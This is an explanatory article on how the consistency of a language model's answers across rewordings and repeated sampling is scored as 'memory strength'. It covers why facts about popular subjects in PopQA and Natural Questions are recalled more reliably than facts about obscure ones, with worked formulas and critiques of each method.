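# Memory strength in language models: how it is measured, and why popular facts are recalled more reliably

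## Facts in a model's weights, and which subjects count as popular

Memory strength is a score for how firmly a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, holds a fact. Researchers calculate it by asking the model the same question several times, without giving it a document to consult, and measuring how much its answers vary. Models tend to do well on questions about famous people and places and badly on questions about obscure ones. The usual explanation is that famous subjects appeared more often in the text the model learned from.

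PopQA, a set of about 14,000 test questions, covers famous and obscure subjects. Two of its questions are "What is Edgar Allan Poe's occupation?" and "What is George Rankin's occupation?" *ballast evalsets*, a public collection that reprints PopQA items, lists 287,843 monthly Wikipedia page views for Poe and 142 for Rankin. "Poet", "journalist" and "playwright" are all accepted answers for Poe, and the correct answer for Rankin is "politician".

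A model counts as sure about Poe if it gives some version of "poet" or "writer" however often people ask and however they phrase the question. A model that is unsure about Rankin might answer "politician" once, then "judge", then "footballer". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, used four wordings to ask Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, who sings the Christmas song "Mary Did You Know". The model answered Mark Lowry to three of them and Brandy Clark to one. Their memory-strength score measures how much the answers vary, with 0 for complete agreement and more negative values for more variation.

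### From training text to an answer

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers, and contains no table of facts. Together the weights turn any stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, which can be a whole word or a piece of one. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and checks, at each position, what probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. If that probability is *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2, and about 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. The training procedure then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to more text.

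A language model learns that Poe was a poet because phrases such as "the American poet Edgar Allan Poe" recur across its training text, and weights that make the right words likely in those places lower the loss. Each appearance of a fact in the training text is one exposure, and Rankin's occupation has had few. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains that a fact's average contribution to the weight updates is proportional to its share of the training text. A rare fact therefore contributes seldom, and later updates from more common material often overwrite its effect. The model can also lower its loss on rare names with a generic guess that suits most people of that sort.

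Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To answer a question, the model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around it then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The software adds that word to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next word, until the answer is complete. If the software draws "judge" early in a sentence, the rest of the sentence will therefore describe a judge's career.

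A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose that after the words "George Rankin was a" only three continuations have any real chance, with the invented scores below.

| Next word | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| judge | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
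| lawyer | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| politician | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a temperature of 1, ten draws will all be "judge" less than 2% of the time. For Poe, suppose the scores are 6 for "poet", 1 for "journalist" and 0 for "sailor". "Poet" then has a probability of 99%, and ten draws will all be "poet" about 91% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring word every time for both men. Ten repeats of the Rankin question then give the same wrong answer, without showing how close the other candidates' scores were.

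Many systems also cut off unlikely words before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* set to 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "judge" and "lawyer" together reach 91%, so the right answer, "politician", is cut and can never appear. Badhe and colleagues list this cutoff as one way a model loses rare facts, since these methods often discard the correct word for an obscure subject.

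Sampling is only one reason a model's answers vary. The scores depend on every word of the preceding text, so rewording a question changes them and can change which word scores highest. The answer can therefore change even at a temperature of zero.

All of this assumes that the model answers from its weights alone, which is called closed-book question answering. Mallen and colleagues (2022), who built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this by giving their models the bare question in a plain template, with no passage to read. They marked an answer right if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer. Many products now let a model search the web first, which makes the question open-book, so it no longer tests the weights alone.

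### How few subjects take most of the mentions

Ordinary text mentions some subjects far more often than others. The standard description is Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, and the tenth appears a tenth as often. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described it in the 1930s, although *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1916 publication by Estoup. Names follow the same pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports counts for 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish all its training data. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear far less.

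If 1,000 subjects follow the law exactly and the most mentioned has 1,000 mentions, the tenth has 100, the hundredth has 10 and the last has one. The total is about 7,485 mentions. The top ten subjects, 1% of the list, account for 39% of the mentions, the top hundred for 69%, and the bottom 500 for 9%. The many subjects with few mentions each are called the long tail.

Attention is more concentrated in some categories than in others. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) gathered a year of Wikipedia page views for 40,914 rivers and 7,347 car models. A third of all river views went to 81 rivers (0.2%), including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze, while the Pequonnock River is in the tail. For cars, a third of the views went to 267 models (3.6%). If views had followed Zipf's law exactly, only about 23 rivers and 13 cars would have accounted for a third, so the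 law gives the general shape here but overstates how much a few names dominate.

### Estimating popularity

Popularity means how much attention a subject gets. Researchers use it mostly as a stand-in for how often the subject appears in a model's training data, and they estimate popularity in three main ways.

Wikipedia page views are the most common measure of a subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues chose monthly views for PopQA because they are easy to get, whereas counting mentions in the training text means matching names to subjects across billions of words, which gives noisy results. Outsiders can't count mentions at all for models such as GPT-3, whose training text OpenAI never released.

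Another way to measure a subject's popularity is to count its statements in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia and stores facts as short entries such as "George Rankin – occupation – politician". *Beyond Questions* (2026) ranks its subjects this way and divides them into three groups, each much larger than the one before, with the most popular subjects in the smallest. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines the statement count with page views, links, the length of the subject's page and other figures.

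Counting a subject's mentions in an open training corpus comes closest to measuring how often a model was exposed to facts about it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens behind two OLMo models and counted each subject's name and aliases. The indexing took 16 large machines seven days. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases such as "us", which can mean the United States or the pronoun. Obscure subjects are also more likely to share a name, and Braslavski and colleagues found eight Colorado Rivers on English Wikipedia. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses software that links each mention to a Wikipedia entry, which gives one count for the subject under all its names and another for each name. A count of mentions is only a rough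 guide to exposure, since a text can name Poe many times and never give his birthplace.

Different measures of popularity often give different results. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares Wikidata counts with counts in Dolma, the OLMo training text, and reports a rank correlation of only 0.26. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put subjects in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), the sports network ESPN and the computer maker Dell are each the answer to at least 15 facts in a database, yet each appears only once in the sampled Wikipedia text. Page views can also differ between languages. For natural disasters, Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between views of the English and Chinese pages.

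Page views can separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but they are a very poor guide to which of two obscure subjects appears more often in a model's training data. Mozafari and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.76 between page views and training counts across people, places, organisations, artworks and products. But for each type they had picked the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned subjects from a larger sample and left out the middle. A measure that separated those two groups but ordered the subjects within each at random would already score 0.75. Within the groups, the correlation was 0.41 for the popular subjects and 0.10 for the rare ones.

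The other test is whether page views match what a model itself finds familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, ran it on 22 open models. They gave each model a bare name with no question around it and took the average log-probability of the name's tokens:

Fam(*e*) = (1/*L*) Σ log *P*(*t*ₗ | the tokens before it)

Here *e* is the name, *L* is the number of tokens in it and *t*ₗ is the token at position *l*. Names that are easier for the model to predict score closer to zero, which counts as more familiar. The rank correlation between this score and page views averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 0.85 for the version with 32 billion. The correlation was generally stronger for larger models, which Abdallah and colleagues attribute to richer training.

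That is decent support for page views as a stand-in, but the score measures familiarity with a string of letters rather than with a particular subject. For example, PopQA includes the question "What is Paris's occupation?", which refers to an actor whose page gets 126 views a month. A model's familiarity with the word "Paris" has almost nothing to do with him.

### Natural Questions and PopQA

*Natural Questions*, from Google, is one of two question sets that recur in research on memory strength. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built it from anonymised queries that people had typed into the search engine. They showed each query to an annotator beside a Wikipedia page from the top five results. The annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short one, typically a name, or recorded that the page had none. The set has 307,373 training questions, 7,830 for development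 and 7,842 for testing.

The original task was to find the answer in the page. Researchers can test closed-book recall with *NQ-Open*, which drops the page and keeps only questions with short answers of at most five tokens. Its validation set has 3,610 questions. One of them, "names of the metropolitan municipalities in south africa", has seven accepted answers, including the City of Johannesburg and Buffalo City. Since the questions come from what people search for, their subjects are mostly well known. Mallen and colleagues noticed this when they matched the questions to Wikipedia entries, and it was one of their reasons for building another dataset.

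Mallen and colleagues built PopQA from Wikidata facts of 16 types, such as occupation, birthplace, director and capital, using one question template for each type. For example, the fact that the actor Zijah Sokolović was born in Sarajevo becomes "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" Each question is listed with the monthly page views of its subject, which range from 2 to 15.1 million in *popqa retrieval top20*, a copy of the dataset with search results attached.

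A purely random sample of Wikidata facts would have covered almost only obscure subjects, so PopQA's sampling favored better-known ones. It kept a fact only if the subject's names occurred more than exp(8*R* − 6) times in an 800-megabyte sample of web text, where *R* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subject with eight or more mentions always passes, a subject with one mention passes three times in four, and a subject with none never does. PopQA's long tail therefore excludes the most obscure subjects in Wikidata.

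Some of its questions are also easy to guess, so a model can be right about an obscure subject by luck. Mallen and colleagues found that models often give the most common answer when a question type has few possible answers, such as "red" for a colour, and that a person's name can reveal their nationality.

Li and colleagues measured memory strength on both sets, using Natural Questions to represent popular knowledge and PopQA to represent the long tail. But a gap between the two could come partly from the wording or the kind of fact, because people typed the Natural Questions in their own words about whatever they wanted to know, while PopQA repeats 16 fixed questions with different names. These differences affect comparisons within PopQA less. The questions about Poe and Rankin, for example, are identical except for the name.

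## Memory strength measured by asking one question in seven wordings

Li and colleagues built their memory-strength score to predict when a model will keep its own answer even if a document gives a different one. They assumed that a model that remembers a fact strongly will give the same answer to any rewording that keeps the question's meaning. The score needs only the model's answers, so it works for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, whose weights are not public, as well as for open models such as Llama 2.

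### From one question to seven answers

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, writes seven paraphrases of each question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then compares each paraphrase with the original and labels the pair "Same" or "Contradicted". If the label is "Contradicted", GPT-3.5 writes new paraphrases until one is labeled "Same". For a Natural Questions item about the number of episodes in season 4 of the television drama *Chicago Fire*, the paraphrases might include "How long was the fourth season of Chicago Fire, in episodes?" and "What was the episode count for Chicago Fire season 4?"

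The model under test answers each of the seven paraphrases closed-book. The prompt limits each answer to one sentence with only a subject and an object, which keeps out explanations and hedges.

Llama 3.1 8B then sorts the answers one at a time into answer clusters, which are groups of answers with the same meaning. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins an existing cluster if Llama labels it "Same" as any answer already there, and otherwise starts a new one. For example, "There are 23 episodes" and "Season 4 has twenty-three episodes" should end up in the same cluster, and "There are 22 episodes" should go in a different one.

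Most of this measure comes from self-detection, a method for catching a chatbot's false statements without an outside reference, which Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023) described in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*. In one example, they asked ChatGPT in two wordings who wrote the lyrics of the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja". It named Ravi Shankar Sharma the first time and Pyarelal Santoshi the second, but the right answer is Vanshidhar Shukla.

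Zhao and colleagues used ten rephrasings, and each model wrote its own paraphrases and sorted its own answers. They set the temperature to zero for the answers so that any differences came from the wording. They also measured how unusual the question's wording was to the model, using the negative log-probability of its tokens. They then trained a classifier to combine all the measures and predict whether the answer was false. In the same year, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023) applied a similar cluster measure to four paraphrases of each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

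Li and colleagues kept only the clusters. They also used the same two helper models for every model they tested, so a weak model's own bad paraphrasing or sorting does not worsen its score.

### Working out the score

The score for a question *Q* is

*S*(*Q*) = Σᵢ (*N*ᵢ/*n*) log(*N*ᵢ/*n*)

where *N*ᵢ is the number of answers in cluster *i* and *n* is the number of paraphrases, here seven. The expression is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over categories, without its usual minus sign. Every fraction is at most 1, so every logarithm is zero or negative and the score never rises above 0.

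If six answers agree and one differs, the cluster of six contributes (6/7) × log(6/7), which is 0.857 × −0.154, or about −0.13. The differing answer contributes (1/7) × log(1/7), which is 0.143 × −1.946, or about −0.28. The total is −0.41, and two thirds of it comes from the differing answer.

These figures use the natural logarithm. Li and colleagues write only "log", but they sort the scores into groups ranging from −2 to 0, and no other common base fits that range. Seven different answers score −1.95 with the natural logarithm. The score would be −2.81 in base 2, which is below the range, and −0.85 in base 10, which would leave the lowest group empty.

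Seven answers can form only 15 combinations of cluster sizes, so the score can take only 15 values. The table lists them all, with the four groups that Li and colleagues use. "5–1–1" means five answers agreed and the other two differed from them and from each other.

| Group | Range | Possible splits and their scores |
|---|---|---|
| High | −0.25 to 0 | 7 (0) |
| Mid-high | −0.5 to −0.25 | 6–1 (−0.41) |
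| Mid-low | −1 to −0.5 | 5–2 (−0.60), 4–3 (−0.68), 5–1–1 (−0.80), 4–2–1 (−0.96) |
| Low | −2 to −1 | 3–3–1 (−1.00), 3–2–2 (−1.08), 4–1–1–1 (−1.15), 3–2–1–1 (−1.28), 2–2–2–1 (−1.35), 3–1–1–1–1 (−1.48), 2–2–1–1–1 (−1.55), 2–1–1–1–1–1 (−1.75), all different (−1.95) |

The top two groups each contain only one pattern of answers, although their names suggest ranges of strength. A question is in the high group only if all seven answers agree, and in the mid-high group only if exactly one differs. These patterns score 0 and −0.41, and no score in between is possible.

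The score can also rank a model lower even though it favours one answer more clearly. A model that gives one answer four times and another three times scores −0.68, while a model that gives one answer five times and two other answers once each scores −0.80. The second model scores lower because entropy increases with the number of different answers as well as with the size of the minority. Counting how often the top answer appears would be a better measure of how strongly a model prefers it.

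Seven is also a small sample. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to 90% of all possible fair wordings of a question. If the seven wordings are a random draw from these, all seven answers will agree 48% of the time and split 6–1 another 37% of the time. The remaining 15% of the time, the question will fall into one of the lower groups. The same underlying consistency can therefore put a question in any of several groups, and the difference between high and mid-high for one question means little. Averages over a thousand questions are much steadier. Zhao and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 rephrasings with ChatGPT and found that using more helped slightly. A model that does not know the answer can be right by luck on a few wordings, but is less likely to stay right as more are added.

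The lowest possible score also depends on the number of wordings. Ten different answers to ten wordings score −2.30, so scores from studies with different numbers of wordings are not directly comparable.

### Steadier answers on Natural Questions

Li and colleagues published the final version of the paper in July 2025, with results for six models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.2 3B, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Each model answered 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,667 from Natural Questions. An appendix plots how many questions fell into each of eight score bins. The bins are a quarter of a point wide, so the top one again holds only unanimous answers.

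All six models had stronger memory on Natural Questions than on PopQA. Most Natural Questions items were in the top bin, so the models usually gave the same answer to all seven wordings. Many more PopQA questions were in the lower bins. Larger models were generally more consistent than smaller ones, and GPT-4 was much more consistent than the small Llama models.

Li and colleagues suggest, as "a possible explanation", that Natural Questions covers more commonly discussed subjects, which "may have been encountered more frequently" in training, and that this would make the facts easier to recall. They did not test this explanation. They could not have counted mentions in the six models' training text, because the developers have not released it. But they could have used PopQA's page views to check whether scores within its 1,000 questions rise with popularity, which would have kept the question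 templates the same.

The earlier work by Zhao and colleagues points weakly in the same direction. Google returned about 10.9 million search results for questions that ChatGPT answered correctly and 7.5 million for questions it got wrong. Bing returned 2.6 million and 1.3 million, respectively. These figures link the attention a subject gets to whether the answer is right, but not to how much the answers vary.

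### Other differences between the two question sets

The two sets differ in more than popularity, and each difference could widen or narrow the gap. Abdallah and colleagues note that in standard question sets popularity is mixed up with how hard the question is and how plausible the wrong answers are. They also found that the correct answers in Natural Questions range widely from obscure to popular, so it is only roughly a set of popular facts.

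#### Which questions got in

The PopQA sample had already been filtered for firm answers. Li and colleagues took it from a dataset that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built for *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, a study of how models react to documents that contradict them. Xie and colleagues had each model answer PopQA questions and write a supporting passage, and they dropped any question the model said it could not answer. They then gave the model its own passage and asked again, dropping the question if the answer changed, because the model's belief might not be firm. The second check removed 4.7% of ChatGPT's answers and 2.3% of Llama 2 70B's. Li and colleagues drew their 1,000 questions at random from those that passed both checks for all six models.

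The Natural Questions sample, taken from an earlier test set on contradicting documents by Longpre and colleagues, was not filtered this way before memory strength was measured. The filter therefore favoured PopQA, but memory was still weaker on its questions. Without the filter, the gap would probably be somewhat larger.

#### How people phrase the questions

Natural Questions queries often include some context, as in "who has the most big ten championships in football", while PopQA's templates supply only a name and a relation. If several people share the name, a model could answer about a different person from one wording to the next, which would lower its score even if it knew the facts about each of them.

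Li and colleagues found that 127 items in Natural Questions are not questions, such as "latest season on keeping up with the kardashians". The right answer to that one changed every year or so while the show was running, so a model that had read about many seasons might well give several answers.

Variation of this kind has little to do with rarity. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) treats the two as separate properties of a fact. It uses page views to estimate how often a model saw the fact, and calls this "parametric strength", a different use of "strength" from the one here. It uses how rarely people edit the matching Wikidata entry to estimate whether the fact has one settled version. Across a sample of 450, the two estimates had a correlation of −0.002. Both are rough, but if they are even partly right, a fact can be both popular and unsettled, and a low memory-strength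 score does not show whether the model saw too little about the fact or saw several conflicting versions.

#### What kind of answer the question needs

More than half of the Natural Questions items (878 of 1,667) ask who did something, and about a sixth ask when. None of PopQA's 16 question types calls for a date. This matters because models are steadier on some kinds of answer than on others, as Li and colleagues found when they split part of Natural Questions by answer type:

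| Model | People | Places | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.61 | −0.43 | −0.44 |

Within one question set, the average shifts by up to 0.18 depending on the kind of answer, and the hardest kind differs between the two models. The dates alone explain little, since leaving them out would lower ChatGPT's average over these questions only from −0.43 to −0.45, and the Llama model's from −0.56 to −0.59. But PopQA also has occupations, genres, colours and sports, which are rare in Natural Questions, and some of those have several correct answers. A model that called Poe a poet, then a journalist, then a playwright would be right every time but have a low memory-strength score.

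#### Whether the questions were in the training text

Google published Natural Questions, with its answers, in 2019. PopQA came out with *When Not to Trust Language Models* in December 2022. Meta released the two Llama 2 models in July 2023, so their training text could easily include copies of Natural Questions but is much less likely to include PopQA. A model whose training text included a file of test questions, with "who sings" some song next to its answer, would have been trained on exactly this task.

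The paraphrases weaken this advantage but don't remove it, since a model can learn the link between song and singer from the file and then use it for other wordings. How much this contributes is unknown. Learning from the file would also count as exposure in a literal sense, but the frequency explanation is about how much people write about a subject.

#### How the paraphrases were made

For Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 paraphrased each of the 1,667 questions separately, producing 11,669 new wordings. For PopQA, it paraphrased the 16 question templates, and Li and colleagues then inserted the names, so 112 wordings covered all 1,000 questions.

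A bad paraphrase therefore affects many more questions in PopQA than in Natural Questions. If GPT-3.5 turned "Who was the composer of X?" into "Who performed X?" and the equivalence check missed the error, it would spoil one question in Natural Questions but every composer question in PopQA. Each of those questions could then get a stray answer unrelated to the model's memory. With 1,000 questions of 16 types, an average type has about 62, so one bad template could move 6% of the sample from unanimous to 6–1.

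Some paraphrases change a question's meaning. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 by hand and found that 95% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of open questions kept the meaning. If that rate held for each of the seven wordings independently, about 30% of questions would have at least one wording with a different meaning. The rate in Li and colleagues' study may be better, since GPT-3.5 generated new paraphrases until Llama accepted one. But their equivalence prompt requires only that the two questions describe "the same thing", so it could accept a question about a song's composer as equivalent to one about its singer, because both describe the same song.

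#### How well the answers were sorted

Sorting errors have a large effect near the top of the scale. If a model gives seven matching answers and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly puts one in its own cluster, the score drops from 0 to −0.41 and the question moves down a group. If the answers split 6–1 and Llama wrongly merges the odd one with the rest, the question moves up.

Zhao and colleagues checked 400 clusters by hand and estimated the precision on open questions at 89% for ChatGPT and 90% for GPT-4. It was lower for two small open models, at 83% for Vicuna 13B and 81% for Llama 2 13B. Llama 3.1 8B is newer and smaller than all four. Li and colleagues report hand checks only of other steps: whether a passage supports a claim (99% correct) and whether the right word was swapped in an altered answer (98%).

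Sorting could be worse for obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 8B's training data surely includes many sentences containing both "New York City" and "NYC". The model is less likely to match two spellings of a Balkan village, and more likely to treat them as a contradiction. A model that reliably recalls facts about the village would then look unsure of them, and the popularity gap would partly reflect sorting errors.

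The order of the answers can also affect the clusters, because an answer joins a cluster if it matches any member. For example, if the answers are "poet", "poet and journalist" and "journalist", in that order, all three may end up in one cluster because "journalist" matches the combined answer. If the combined answer comes last, "poet" and "journalist" are already in separate clusters.

### Comparisons within a single design

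Comparing popular and obscure subjects within one question set avoids most of these problems. Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024) did this in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* and got what looks like the opposite result. They wrote ten wordings for each PopQA question type and put the questions to Llama 2 models of several sizes. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched the correct answer (an F1 score), and defined a question's "variety" as the standard deviation of its ten scores. On questions about who wrote a film's screenplay, variety rose with popularity in all four models they plotted. They concluded that popular questions make models more sensitive to wording.

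But this measure tracks variation in how correct the answers are, not in the answers themselves. If a model gives ten different wrong names, every mark is 0, so the variety is 0, the same as for ten identical right answers. Li and colleagues' formula would give the ten wrong names the lowest possible score. If every answer is either fully right or fully wrong, the standard deviation of the marks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of right answers. It is 0 when *p* is 0, 0.46 when *p* is 0.3, and largest, at 0.5, when half of the answers are right.

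Llama 2 7B answered only 24% of PopQA questions correctly in tests by Xie and colleagues. It presumably gets close to none of the obscure ones right, so "variety" has to be low there and has to rise with popularity as the model goes from almost never right to sometimes right. The result is compatible with the popularity gap that Li and colleagues found.

This objection doesn't apply to a second finding by Bajpai and colleagues. Activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, were less similar across wordings when the question was popular. But the probability that the models gave to the correct word also rose with popularity, so the differences in activations did not make the models less likely to be right.

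Giordano and Razniewski (2025) provide better support for Li and colleagues in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, a study that repeated identical prompts instead of rewording them. They had GPT-4.1-mini write out facts about a starting subject, then about every name in those facts, and so on until no new names appeared. They did this ten times each for ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40, with the temperature at zero. Then they checked how far the runs agreed and sorted the names by how many statements each has in Wikidata.

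For Babylon, the overlap between runs was 0.22 for names missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the most popular quarter of names, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. When near-identical names counted as matches, the share that matched between runs rose from 49% to 72% across the same two groups. In the DAX 40 runs, that share rose from 50% for names missing from Wikidata to 81% for the second most popular quarter, then fell to 78% for the most popular.

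The prompts and the kind of task are the same for popular and obscure names here, so they can't explain the pattern. But this is not a test of memory strength as Li and colleagues define it. Agreement between runs depends on which names the model happens to bring up, and a famous king has more chances to come up than a minor official. Names missing from Wikidata may also include some that the model made up, and there is no reason to expect it to repeat those. Still, the pattern makes it harder to believe that the gap between PopQA and Natural Questions comes only from how the two sets were put together.

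### Nothing in the score depends on the right answer

The formula uses only the sizes of the clusters, so seven identical wrong answers score 0, just as seven identical right ones do. Wrong answers are common on PopQA. In closed-book tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 got 49% of the questions wrong and Llama 2 7B got 76% wrong. They kept the wrong answers when they filtered the data because a model stores those in its weights too. One of the remaining questions was who produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*. ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff instead of Otto Preminger and wrote a fluent paragraph about Ransohoff's career.

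The finding that models have stronger memory on Natural Questions strictly shows only that their answers vary less across the seven wordings. Li and colleagues also conclude that the models "have more knowledge" of that set, but this would require steady answers to be usually right, which they did not measure.

Zhao and colleagues checked this for their own version of the method by comparing the model's answers with known correct answers and measuring how well disagreement between wordings picked out the false ones. They used the area under a precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores roughly the percentage of answers that are false. On ComQA, a set of questions from a community question-and-answer site, disagreement between wordings scored 43 for ChatGPT, against 27 for random guessing, and 59 for GPT-4, against 23. The gains were smaller on FaVIQ,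 another set of factual questions: 60 against 46 for ChatGPT, and 56 against 38 for GPT-4.

Disagreement is therefore a useful but far from perfect sign of error for those two models. Results for smaller models were mixed. Vicuna 13B did no better than random guessing on FaVIQ, scoring 30 against 32 for guessing. With Llama 2 13B, asking the original question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 worked better than rewording it, by 59 to 41 on FaVIQ and 65 to 52 on ComQA. This result counts against the idea that rewording is the better probe, at least for a model from the same family as two of the six that Li and colleagues tested.

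Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Scoring correctness directly can avoid this problem. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses 30 paraphrases of each question, with several versions of the instructions and five sampling settings, and counts a fact as accessible if at least one combination gets a correct answer. By that rule, a model has accessible knowledge of George Rankin's occupation if it gives the correct answer, "politician", once and answers "judge" 29 times, whereas Li and colleagues' formula would assign a stronger memory to a model that answers "judge" every time.

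## Measuring recall by sampling the same question many times

Researchers can also ask the model an identically worded question many times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers differ only because of random sampling. They can summarise the answers in several ways, which can lead to quite different conclusions about how well the model recalls the same fact.

Suppose a model answers "What is George Rankin's occupation?" ten times at a temperature of 1. The correct answer is "politician". The table shows invented answers, with the probability the model gives each exact string.

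| Answer | Times drawn | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4 | 36% |
| He was a judge | 2 | 18% |
| Politician | 2 | 20% |
| He was a politician | 1 | 8% |
| Lawyer | 1 | 8% |

### Semantic entropy

Ordinary entropy counts "Judge" and "He was a judge" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which counts answers with the same meaning as one. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three strings is 0.94, which suggests serious doubt. Counting the first two as one answer lowers it to 0.33.

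The method starts by sampling several answers and recording their probabilities. A second, smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, then compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same cluster only if each implies the other, given the question. The last step adds up the probabilities within each cluster and takes the entropy:

*SE*(*x*) = −Σ_c *p*(*c*|*x*) log *p*(*c*|*x*), where *p*(*c*|*x*) = Σ_{s∈c} *p*(*s*|*x*)

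Here *x* is the question, *c* is a cluster and *s* is an answer in it. A score of 0 means complete agreement, and higher scores mean more variation.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a "discrete" version of semantic entropy for models whose probabilities are hidden, which replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the sampled answers. The ten answers above form clusters of six, three and one, which gives 0.90. The probabilities in the table, rescaled to add up to 1, give 0.88. Treating all five strings as different answers would give 1.47. The discrete version uses the same formula as Li and colleagues' paraphrase score with the sign reversed, so the only real difference is where the answers come from.

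The clustering rule is stricter than theirs, though. "Poet and journalist" implies "poet", but "poet" doesn't imply "poet and journalist", so the rule puts them in separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues found this problem with a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998, and the method marked the model as unsure. The method can also group answers that should be separate. OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind both papers, describes in a blog post a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

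Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, drawing ten answers per question. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over exact strings. The discrete version did about as well as the full one, which suggests that scores based only on counts can work well. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that the wrong answer is rated as more certain in about a fifth of such pairs.

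### The share of answers that are right

Semantic entropy doesn't measure whether any of the answers are correct. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, needed to measure correctness because they wanted to know whether training a model further on facts it lacked would make it invent more answers. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions built from Wikidata facts, as PopQA's are.

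One method puts four solved examples before each question to show the model the expected format, and repeats the question with ten different sets of examples. For each of these ten prompts, it collects one answer at a temperature of zero and 16 at 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. *P*₀ is the share of the ten zero-temperature answers that exactly match the correct one, and *P*₊ is the same share for the 160 answers sampled at 0.5. The method uses these two shares to sort facts into four categories.

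| Category | Definition | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | *P*₀ = 1 | 19,528 |
| Maybe known | 0 < *P*₀ < 1 | 20,674 |
| Weakly known | *P*₀ = 0 and *P*₊ > 0 | 13,825 |
| Unknown | *P*₀ = 0 and *P*₊ = 0 | 27,673 |

The capital of Toledo District, in Belize, was classed as "maybe known". At a temperature of zero, the model gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, with some prompts and the national capital, Belmopan, with others. Scott McGrew's occupation was classed as "weakly known". The model's answers at a temperature of zero included "film director" and "actor", and it gave the right answer, "journalist", only when sampling at a temperature above zero.

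The categories predict later behaviour. After further training on a natural mix of these facts, the model answered 98% of highly known test questions correctly, 68% of maybe known, 14% of weakly known and 2% of unknown. Gekhman and colleagues also found that when they used fewer than ten prompts to categorise the questions, the model later answered more of the "unknown" ones correctly. Resampling a single prompt would therefore have missed some knowledge, even though the question was the same in every prompt.

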